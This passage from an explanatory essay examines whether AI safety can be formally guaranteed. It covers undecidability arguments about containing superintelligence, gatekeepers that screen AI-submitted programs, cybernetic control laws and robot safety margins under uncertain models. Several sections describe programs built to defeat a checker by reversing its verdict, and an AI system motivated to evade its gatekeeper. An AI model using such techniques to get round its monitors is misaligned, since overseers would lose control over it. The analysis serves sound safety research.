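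Goldhaber later put his chances below 10 per cent but did not concede. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical hardware to start within six months, and none had. At these odds he breaks even with about a 9 per cent chance of winning, so he could accept the bet without thinking the lock likely. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a verified design, and Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win at the first deadline.

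A win because nobody built the lock would be evidence about effort and timing more than about what is possible, though it would still count against the expectation that such projects would start quickly. If someone built a verified lock and an expert picked it, people would learn more, because they could examine where the model differed from the physical lock. If the lock survived, that would be an impressive proof about a physical object under attack, but a lock is a simple case, with few moving parts and familiar mechanics.

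Even for a lock, the specification is hard to write. One participant in the discussion asked whether a custom-built device would count as picking, and another replied that defining the term was a large part of the difficulty. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock that had no formal proof but illustrates the problem. The lock moves its key inside the mechanism, which makes ordinary picking difficult. A lock picker known as Lock Noob inserted a blank brass key, turned it gently, and filed it down wherever the pins left marks. The lock opened after more than an hour. A proof that defined picking as manipulating the pins with a tool could have been correct without covering this attack. Omohundro accepts that every formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most secure infrastructure, he would include every agent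 that obeys the laws of physics.

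## The case that general guarantees are impossible in principle

The practical sceptics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Some computer scientists go further and argue that even with a perfect model and an agreed definition of harm, no procedure could determine for every AI system whether it is safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this conclusion on a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936.

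### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of another program as input and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. G is written to run forever if H's output is "it stops" and to stop if H's output is "it runs forever". When G is run on its own text, H's output about G is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

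If a program stops, running it will eventually show that, but waiting can't show that a program will never stop. Turing's theorem rules out only a method that can determine whether any given program stops. Many individual cases are easy, such as a program that prints one line and ends.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so a checker can decide whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines.

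### A perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem

The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker called Harm always finishes and correctly reports, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then carries out a harmful action.
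3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops, so it harms humans exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" applies computability theory to AI. It calls a system containable if a control strategy blocks it from acting when it would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise, so blocking everything does not count. The paper then assumes that a superintelligent system could simulate any program on any input, and concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

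The theorem's proof does not depend on intelligence, since HaltHarm needs only two lines of code. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that developers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write code that is easy to verify, and an AI system need not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that a complex system may still be unpredictable in practice, a serious risk that does not follow from the theorem.

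Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that to help with epidemics or poverty, a superintelligent system must be able to express any computation and take the state of the world as its input. However, a system that can run any computation need not be able to take every action. In their own proof, they treat running T as harmless because T is isolated, and the harm comes only from the action that follows. A gatekeeper that checks each action before it takes effect does not have to predict everything the system might compute.

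### What finite evidence can confirm

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks what a gatekeeper could establish about programs that an AI assistant submits. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read the code and has unlimited time, but every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules. A program must never perform a forbidden operation, must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, and must eventually answer every request.

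| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the operation | Yes | No |
| Keep the secret out of the output | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes, but in the worst case at a cost near the limit |

A record of the forbidden operation proves a violation of the first rule, but a clean record of a thousand steps does not prove compliance, because the next step may violate it. For confidentiality, two published outputs that contain different numbers prove a leak, but one output being shorter does not, because the program may be slow rather than stopped. A request without an answer may still get one later, and an answer to one request does not prove that the next will be answered.

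These are special cases of a more general theorem. Evidence can confirm every program that belongs to a category exactly when two conditions hold. Each such program must produce a finite record of visible behaviour that proves it belongs, whatever it does later, and a machine must be able to list all the records that count as proof. A gatekeeper can therefore confirm that a program publishes a signed statement before it acts, but cannot always confirm that a program never does a particular thing. Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules, where possible, so that a finite record can confirm compliance.

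One example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Test runs of up to a million steps found no violation, but certifying the program would require proving the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for evidence by which the rulebook would certify it, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program never does anything forbidden. If the rulebook's checking code is n bits long, the program is n bits plus a constant, which can be much larger than n. In tests with four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the additional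 code took up more than 900 characters.

### A time limit and its cost

With a time limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can check a program by running it for T steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to react is wrong. In the worst case, checking a program in advance therefore takes about as much computation as running it in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation if it occurs.

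Tegmark and Omohundro's point about finite memory applies here too. If a program with m bits of memory has not performed the forbidden operation after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never perform the operation. But a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case.

### How often random programs cause trouble

To measure how often ordinary programs cause such problems, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. The instructions could copy and count numbers, jump to another line, publish a value or perform the forbidden operation. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had broken no rule by then. The correct answer was known for programs that stopped, provably repeated themselves or could be shown to be safe from their text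 alone. The error rates exclude the rest.

Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly permitted 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. For confidentiality, even a 4,096-step test wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length. These programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so the outputs never matched when the test stopped.

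Programs written to defeat a checker gave very different results. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs that obtained the checker's verdict and did the opposite, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. The random sample suggests that difficult programs are rare when nobody is trying to write one, but it provides little evidence about an AI system that has a reason to evade its gatekeeper.

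### Complexity, trust and self-modification

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) considers records that each contain an AI system's input, its output and the policy that the output must obey. A record's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Hasan proves that any sound formal theory has a threshold n such that the theory cannot prove that a record is both compliant and more complex than n. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity.

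This conclusion does not follow, because the obstacle is proving that a record is complex. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown that a formal theory cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold, whether or not the string obeys a policy. Suppose the policy requires only that the first bit of the record is 0. Half of all records comply, including extremely complex ones, and a verifier can certify each of them by reading one bit, without proving that the record is complex.

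*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under strict definitions of those terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

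In the simplest version of the proof, a program queries the AI system about whether the program always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops. A safe system cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false. A human who trusts the system can infer this and so prove that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer. The system therefore fails the definition of general intelligence.

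The result excludes much less than the words "safe" and "general" suggest. Safety here concerns false claims rather than harmful actions, and a system does not count as generally intelligent if it fails a single problem that refers to itself. A human expert would also fail on a similar program written about that expert. Panigrahy and Sharan state that the result might not apply to looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice.

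*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines alignment as a property of the function a system computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this property for every system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But a system that modifies itself may become a different one, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can even list all the statements true of every finite structure.

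He also proves that for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next change will preserve the system's safety status. He concludes that automatic certification can last only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes. That conclusion goes beyond the theorem, because the theorem also covers systems whose present safety is unknown.

Suppose a system is safe if it answers every input and never returns 0. Each modification adds 1 to all its answers, except that a system that returns 7 for input 0 becomes one that always returns 0. This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions. A system that always returns 5 becomes unsafe at the third modification, but one that always returns 8 then returns 9, 10, 11 and so on. A short proof shows that this second system is always safe, even though it never stops changing. For any system already known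 to be safe, a checker can predict whether the next modification is safe by running the current system on input 0.

### Requisite variety and the good regulator

A control-theoretic version of the impossibility argument starts from the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Ashby describes a game in which a disturbance picks a row of a table and a regulator, having seen the row, picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column and that the table has 12 rows and three columns. Each outcome can then occur in at most three rows, so the regulator cannot narrow the 12 possible disturbances to fewer than four outcomes. If variety V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this gives

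V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator).

Some recent papers on AI state the law without the condition on columns. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states as a theorem that complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) requires a gate on an AI system to distinguish enough classes to cover the diversity of the system's behaviour.

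The strong form is false in general. A gate that faces a thousand kinds of fraudulent payment can block them all, and the money stays in the account each time. The "block" column then contains the same outcome a thousand times, so two responses, send and block, are enough. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for variety that the system absorbs by itself, and gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by moving randomly either more or less often.

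The payment gate still has to recognise which payments to block. It needs to tell apart cases that call for different responses, as Zhong and Zhu's invoice software did, but it doesn't need to track every difference in the agent's behaviour. The law does set a limit when many disturbances each require their own response. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that only responses a controller will actually use count towards its variety. An operator with a hundred controls may have very little variety in this sense if warnings arrive too late for the controls to be used.

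*The CASE Framework* (2026) combines the law with the good regulator theorem in its discussion of human oversight. It repeats the popular version of the theorem, that every good regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates, which is stronger than what the original paper proves. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) judge a regulator by how much the outcome varies, measured by its entropy. They prove that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. "Model" only has to mean this, so a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it counts as one, because the temperature determines its action.

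Conant and Ashby acknowledge that regulators that are not models can do equally well, but call them unnecessarily complex. Low entropy also does not imply a good outcome, since a heater that keeps a room at exactly 40 degrees minimizes entropy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original proof does not establish the claim in its title, and they offer a replacement theorem. In their theorem, whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what the agent senses, though these beliefs may be trivial. Neither theorem shows that people need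 a detailed model of an AI system's mind to control it, and the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system works without a detailed model of the pilot's mind.

### Choosing programs that can be verified

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system has a desired property. They conclude that developers can instead start with a finite set of components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This method yields infinitely many systems that provably have the property.

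Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that, like a shield, works with an unverified model. The filter replaces any output that a judge function rejects with a default output that the function accepts. This requires the model to always stop and produce an output to check. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never stop, so they would limit the number of steps. The filter avoids the need to test every input in advance, which would take more than 10³⁰ tests for inputs of only 100 bits, but someone still has to write the judge function.

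Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof, as in proof-carrying code. Alfonseca and colleagues expect a checker that has to judge every machine to make some errors, but these can all be refusals of safe programs. Rice's theorem allows a checker to be sound, but not both sound and complete.

The "separator" of Pérez-Acle makes this reply exact. Let P be the set of all programs that obey a rule, and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, perhaps because a hospital or a power grid depends on them. A separator is a set A such that

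O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A is a set of programs that includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing that breaks the rule. The gatekeeper may admit or refuse the remaining safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if an algorithm can decide membership in some such A. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting indefinitely, it is enough that evidence can eventually confirm every member of A.

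If a gatekeeper must admit every safe program and no unsafe ones, the impossibility theorem applies. If the only programs it must admit are those that load a number and return it, it can recognise them from their text. Real systems lie between these extremes. For example, the eBPF verifier, which screens extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

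Losing the safe program in the rulebook proof would matter little, because it never does anything visible and a one-line program that idles could replace it. But simple separators can also exclude useful programs. Pérez-Acle tested one on every possible small model of a program with three, four or five states. The separator admitted only models with no forbidden operation, even in parts that would never run. It accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. An exact check was possible for models this small, so the separator rejected safe models because its criterion was crude, not because of the impossibility theorem.

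A separator is easy to find for the grid operator in the earlier example, because a schedule is a short list of numbers and the gatekeeper only has to add them up. Nobody has specified O for a general-purpose agent that writes its own software. Pérez-Acle proposes to take one application at a time, define its programs, define what an observer can see and which programs the gatekeeper must admit, and then ask whether a separator exists.

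## Whether the environment must be deterministic and fully known

A gatekeeper that can tell safe programs from unsafe ones still needs a model of what happens when a program acts on the world. Engineers can prove safety without predicting a single future or fully knowing the present, if they accept lower performance or a weaker conclusion. Dickson, by contrast, thinks a strong proof would need detailed and complete data about the starting conditions, which is partly why he doubts that anyone can supply such a model for the gravest AI threats.

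### From one outcome to a set of distributions

Suppose a warehouse robot can brake at 2 m/s², and people may step out from behind a shelf 4 metres ahead of it. The robot brakes fully the instant someone appears, and it must be at rest before that person reaches it. From speed v, it takes v/2 seconds to stop and travels v²/4 metres. A person who approaches at speed w covers wv/2 metres in that time. The robot is therefore safe if v²/4 + wv/2 ≤ 4, which is the same as

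v ≤ √(w² + 16) − w.

The speed that the engineers can certify depends on how they model people:

| Model | What it assumes about people | Guarantee | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | Everyone approaches at exactly 1.5 m/s | No collision | 2.7 m/s |
| A set of outcomes | Nobody exceeds 3 m/s | No collision | 2.0 m/s |
| A probability distribution | 99.9 per cent stay below 1.5 m/s; the rest run at up to 6 m/s | At most a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision per encounter | 2.7 m/s |
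| A set of distributions | The same, but the share of runners may be anything from 0.1 to 2 per cent | At most a 2 per cent chance per encounter | 2.7 m/s |

The single-outcome model allows a high speed, but it is false as soon as someone hurries. The set of outcomes includes people who hurry, but the robot has to drive about a quarter slower. With a distribution the robot can go fast again, but it will occasionally hit someone, and engineers need data on how often people run. If they don't trust that data, perhaps because people run more often at the end of a shift, they can use a set of distributions. If the warehouse accepts at most a 0.5 per cent chance of a collision per encounter, the robot meets that limit under the single distribution but not under the set. It then has to slow to 1.2 m/s, at which it can stop even for people who run.

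The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows the guarantee to be based on a single world model, a set of models or a distribution over models, and it allows the same options for the specification.

### Worst cases over probabilities

Imprecise probability is the theory of reasoning with sets of distributions. It replaces the single probability of an event A with a lower and an upper probability, the smallest and largest values of p(A) over all distributions p in a set K, called a credal set. For the event that the next person is a runner, these are 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent. A safety proof has to limit the upper probability of harm.

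A robust Markov decision process applies this idea to decisions over time. An ordinary Markov decision process has one distribution over next states for each state s and action a, while the robust version has a set of them, 𝒫(s, a). Let Vₙ(s) be the highest probability of staying safe for n more steps that a controller can guarantee from s. V₀(s) is 1 if s is safe, Vₙ(s) is always 0 if s is unsafe, and for safe states

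Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)Vₙ(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the reachability game again, except that the opponent now picks a distribution instead of a disturbance.

The formula assumes that the worst distribution in one state does not restrict the worst distribution in another, a property called rectangularity. Suppose a cleaning machine has wetted one of two aisles, but nobody knows which. The robot has a 10 per cent chance of slipping in a wet aisle and never slips in a dry one. A route through both aisles therefore has a 90 per cent chance of no slip, whichever aisle is wet. A rectangular model allows both aisles to be wet at once, so it guarantees only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. This is still a sound lower bound, but a warehouse that accepts a 15 per cent risk of slipping would reject the route, even though the actual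 risk is 10 per cent. The estimate would be exact without rectangularity, but the computation can become intractable for large problems.

Ammann mentions infra-Bayesianism as another way to include such ignorance in a world model. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this theory for learners that are smaller than their environment. Guarantees for ordinary Bayesian learners usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment completely. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, such as "nobody here moves faster than 3 m/s", may describe only part of the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

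Formally, the hypothesis is a set H of pairs (m, b). Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a constant of at least 0. The value of a payoff f between 0 and 1 is

E(f) = min over (m, b) in H of (∫f dm + b).

The full definition adds closure conditions and scales H so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has value 1. If every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0, H is equivalent to a credal set.

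The constant b records payoffs in situations that observation has since ruled out. Suppose a drone will receive a weather forecast before it chooses a route, and its engineers have two models. Under model 1, the forecast is "calm" with probability 0.8, in which case the flight is safe. Otherwise the forecast is "storm", with a north wind. Under model 2, the forecast is always "storm", with an east wind. In a storm, route X is safe with probability 0.2 in a north wind and 0.5 in an east wind, and route Y is safe with probability 0.4 in either.

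Before the forecast arrives, a plan to take X in a storm has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84 per cent chance of safety under model 1 and a 50 per cent chance under model 2, so it guarantees 50 per cent. A plan to take Y guarantees only 40 per cent. If the forecast is "storm", a controller that simply updates both models compares X's worst case of 20 per cent with Y's 40 per cent. It switches to Y and loses the original 50 per cent guarantee. The infra-Bayesian update keeps b = 0.8 for model 1, so X still guarantees 50 per cent and Y 40 per cent, and the controller stays with X.

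These theories specify how to calculate with a chosen set of models, but they do not show that the set includes the real environment.

### Sound rather than exact

Ammann argues that a guarantee needs a model that is sound rather than exact. A model that places a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49. She argues that complete data on the starting conditions would be critical for a deterministic model but not for one that allows a range. For example, if the warehouse robot can measure its position only to within 10 centimetres, it can subtract 10 centimetres from the gap.

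Ammann also points out that a model can often leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the simulation represented this contact well enough for the robot to beat most people. This crude model was useful, but it does not count as sound because, as she acknowledges, nobody has certified a limit on its error.

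Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since anyone can make a model sound by widening its limits. The cost becomes clear if the engineers raise the assumed limit on people's speed, with speeds for the robot rounded down:

| Assumed limit on people's speed | Robot's top certified speed |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.7 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 7.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
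| 12 m/s | 0.6 m/s |

Suppose the robot is not worth running below 1 m/s. If the assumed limit on people's speed is above 7.5 m/s, the robot cannot move at a useful speed, and the guarantee is vacuous. A limit of 12 m/s, roughly the top speed of a world-class sprinter, covers everyone on foot but makes the robot too slow to be worth running.

A useful guarantee therefore exists only if some limit is high enough to be true and low enough to let the robot do its work. In a warehouse where nobody sprints, 6 m/s may be such a limit. If forklifts come round the same shelf at 8 m/s, no such limit exists. The engineers can then change the warehouse instead of the model. If they move the shelf so that the robot sees 8 metres ahead, it can drive at 1.2 m/s even with a limit of 12 m/s.

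Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations, meaning limits that are both true and useful, are feasible. The warehouse example shows that he is wrong about braking distances. His objection is much stronger where nobody can state such a limit or change the environment so that one exists.

### How often the model may be wrong

Engineers who cannot show that a model is always sound may be able to show that it rarely fails. Under the framework, a plan then stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the maximum chance of a model error at each step. Over 1,000 steps, reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises this minimum from about 0.37 to about 0.999. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes and about 315 million in a year. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of a safe year, ε would have to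 be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

Evidence for such small values is hard to collect. As with the self-driving car's test miles, 95 per cent confidence that ε is no more than 0.000001 would take about three million independent steps without a model error, and the result would hold only if conditions stayed the same afterwards.

The formula also requires ε to limit the risk at each step given everything that has happened so far, including the robot's own actions, because robots with the same average error rate can have very different chances of an error-free night. For example, three robots could each take 1,000 steps a night with an average error rate of 0.001 per step. The first robot's errors are independent, so 37 per cent of its nights are error-free. The second robot's model is wrong at every step on the one night in a thousand when the floor is wet, and at no other time, so 99.9 per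 cent of its nights are error-free. The third robot makes exactly one error every night, at a random step, so none of its nights are error-free.

If engineers know only that the probability of error at each step, averaged over all possible histories, is at most ε, they can add these probabilities to show that the chance of any error in n steps is at most nε. For ε = 0.000001, this again guarantees a probability of about 0.999 of avoiding error. For ε = 0.001 it guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the third robot. An average over ordinary operation is even less informative about an agent that seeks out states where the model is wrong.

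The bound is too cautious in one respect, because it counts every model error as a safety failure. Many errors are harmless, such as slightly underestimating how slippery a floor is when nobody is nearby.

### Chaos and the laws of physics

Some properties of a chaotic system can be proved for all time, even though its exact state can't be forecast far ahead. A standard example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The gap between two nearby starting values roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in ten billion ruins the forecast after about 33 steps. Yet x provably stays between 0 and 1 forever, because 4x(1 − x) lies between 0 and 1 whenever x does. The stricter requirement that x stay below 0.9 eventually fails from almost every starting value.

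A controller that measures x at every step does not need a long forecast, because a single step multiplies a small measurement error by at most about four. It must also be able to correct x before the error matters. Chaos therefore rules out long plans without feedback, but some bounds still hold.

When a critic raised the three-body problem, in which bodies such as planets and stars can move chaotically, Omohundro replied that things can be proved about a system without simulating it. He gave the example of a weight on a spring, whose constant energy limits its movement arbitrarily far into the future. This does not fully answer the critic, because a weight on a spring is not chaotic. A conserved quantity also helps only if it limits what matters for safety. Energy is constant in the three-body problem too, but two of the bodies can still throw the third out of the system.

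The critic thought such simplifications were very unlikely for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems' behaviour will be hard to predict in detail, and instead proposed constraining the systems and proving that they stay within the constraints.

Omohundro also argues that the fundamental laws behind the required models are already known. Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, he holds that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity describe everything in ordinary human experience. They apply at energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts and away from black holes, neutron stars and the early universe. Chemical bonds are well within that limit, since each involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers have built simpler models on top of these theories, which he thinks AI could soon translate into formal logic.

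One critic offered to bet that some everyday experience depends on physics that nobody yet understands. The critic's more practical objection was that nobody can calculate everyday events from quantum field theory. Engineers use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, often fit them to measurements, and overbuild to suppress whatever the approximations miss. The critic argued that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not work out how water freezes under high pressure.

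Another participant defended the physics, saying that a computer with unlimited power would correctly calculate the freezing point of water. But the same participant estimated that direct calculations from quarks and gluons had reached about two nuclear particles (an oxygen nucleus has 16), and said that the critic was probably right about formal verification. Omohundro himself identifies two steps that physicists cannot yet justify formally in general: the step from quantum equations to the statistics of measurements, and the step from moving particles to statistical mechanics. He would add both as axioms.

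The critics have the stronger argument about safety proofs. Knowing the fundamental physical laws does not give an engineer a model that a verifier can use. Engineers may not need those laws either, because the proof for a braking car requires only the weakest deceleration that the road allows, which can be measured on a test track. Omohundro accepts such measurements and notes that experiments alone can support a probabilistic model if the test conditions match those of use.

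### Experiments with a wrong model

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, tested a safety filter on a simulated race car whose tyres had less grip than the filter's model assumed. Neural networks had learned the car's dynamics and a barrier function from data. For training, a state counted as safe only if at least one simulated emergency manoeuvre would avoid a collision. When the tyres had the grip the networks had learned, the car's planner crashed or left the track on 12 of 200 obstacle courses at 4 m/s without the filter, and on none with it.

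Vamsi and colleagues then reduced the friction without retraining anything and ran 16 courses at each level:

| Friction, compared with training | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Reached the goal without filter | Reached the goal with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 70 per cent | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filter helped even though its model was wrong, but sixteen courses is a small sample, and even the larger gap in unsafe runs could be due to chance (p = 0.07). No proof covers these runs. The filter is allowed to relax its learned barrier when it cannot satisfy the barrier's condition, and it did so in 1.4 and 1.0 per cent of steps at the two reduced friction levels, compared with 0.16 per cent at the original level.

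A more conventional filter made the car less safe because its barrier came from a simpler model that left out tyre slip and motor delays. At 3.5 m/s, the planner alone was unsafe on 1 of 200 courses, but with this filter it was unsafe on 58. The learned filter also failed at 6 m/s, where the front tyres had reached their maximum grip, and steered the car into the wall.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, simulated a humanoid robot whose parts were all 20 per cent heavier than its controller assumed. They had its hands follow circles that would pass through its torso. An ordinary barrier filter prevented only about half of the collisions, whatever limit they set on how fast the margin could shrink.

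Their own filter adds a term that requires extra margin against unknown disturbances of limited size. In theory, this keeps the robot in a set slightly larger than the original safe one, by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. With a strong extra term and a rate of up to 30 per second, the simulated robot had no collisions. Collisions returned when the term was weaker, and also at rates of 35 and above, where the commands became jerky.

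The real robot weighed 102 kilograms, about 6 per cent more than the 96 in its model. While it balanced on one leg, the filter kept each hand within the permitted 62 centimetres of its shoulder. Lee and colleagues tuned the filter by a rule of thumb, starting with cautious settings and loosening them until performance was adequate. They did not derive the settings from a measured limit on the disturbance, so the result is good evidence that the filter works for this robot and these movements, but it does not show that the theorem's conditions were met.

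In both studies, filters with spare margin tolerated moderate errors in a single quantity, such as grip or mass, but the filter with the wrong equations was far more dangerous than no filter.

### Margins certified from data

Engineers can use practice runs to estimate how much spare margin a robot needs, through a method called conformal prediction, as Jahanshahi and Chen do. For each run, they record the largest gap between the robot's true and estimated state. With 500 runs and a target of 95 per cent, they sort the 500 errors and take the 476th smallest as the limit. If the next run comes from the same process as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it stays within the limit is at least 476/501, just over 95 per cent.

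This works for any distribution of errors, and the errors within a run may depend on one another. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and they must come from the same combination of vehicle and controller as the future run. This last requirement is hard to meet because the limit changes the safety filter, which changes how the vehicle moves and so may change its errors. At least 19 runs are needed for 95 per cent confidence and 999 for 99.9 per cent.

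The 95 per cent is an average over runs. If one run in 20 takes place in fog, the vehicle could exceed the limit in every foggy run and still satisfy the guarantee. A driver who sets out in fog needs a separate figure for foggy runs.

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) collect the evidence while the robot is operating. They use an e-value, a nonnegative score that measures evidence against a hypothesis and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In their example, the hypothesis is that at every step the robot has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending up closer to an obstacle than predicted. They start the score at 1, then multiply it by 1.05 after each step where this does not happen and by 0.55 after each step where it does.

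If the true probability is exactly 10 per cent, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and for higher probabilities it is lower. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler in a game that is fair at best. Ville's inequality implies that such a gambler, starting with 1, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A robot whose score reaches 20 can reject the hypothesis with at most a 5 per cent risk of error. Reaching 20 takes 62 steps in a row without a shortfall, and each shortfall takes another 13 clean steps to make up.

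The robot may check the score after every step. It needs no practice runs, and its observations don't have to be independent. It starts with a large margin known to be safe, tests several smaller ones at once, and switches to the smallest one it can certify for present conditions.

However, the certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some earlier moment. Trakas and colleagues illustrate this with simulated share prices and a limit of 5 per cent on the daily risk of a fall larger than the margin. The test certified a margin of 2.3 per cent on day 725, but the risk later rose above the limit again. To use a certificate for control, the engineer must know how fast the risk can rise as the robot's position, its commands and the disturbances change.

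Knowing those limits better makes the method much more useful. In one simulated maze, crude limits left the average margin at 97 per cent of its initial safe value, so the robot gained almost nothing. Limits that accounted for the shape of the obstacles and the size of each margin reduced it to 52 per cent.

The maze tests allowed up to a 30 per cent risk of breaking the barrier condition at each step. If that risk compounds over ten steps, the guaranteed probability of no break is below 3 per cent, which is almost no guarantee for a whole journey, although a break does not necessarily mean a collision.

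Conformal prediction assumes that the future resembles the practice runs, and the e-value method assumes a known limit on how fast conditions can change. Both assumptions are plausible for a robot in a familiar building but harder to defend for powerful AI, because its use is likely to create unprecedented situations. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that such situations will arise.

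### Whether a monitor notices in time

Because the model may be wrong, Ammann proposes adding a runtime monitor. If observations contradict the model, the system switches to a more conservative policy. This can prevent harm only if the first contradiction appears early enough.

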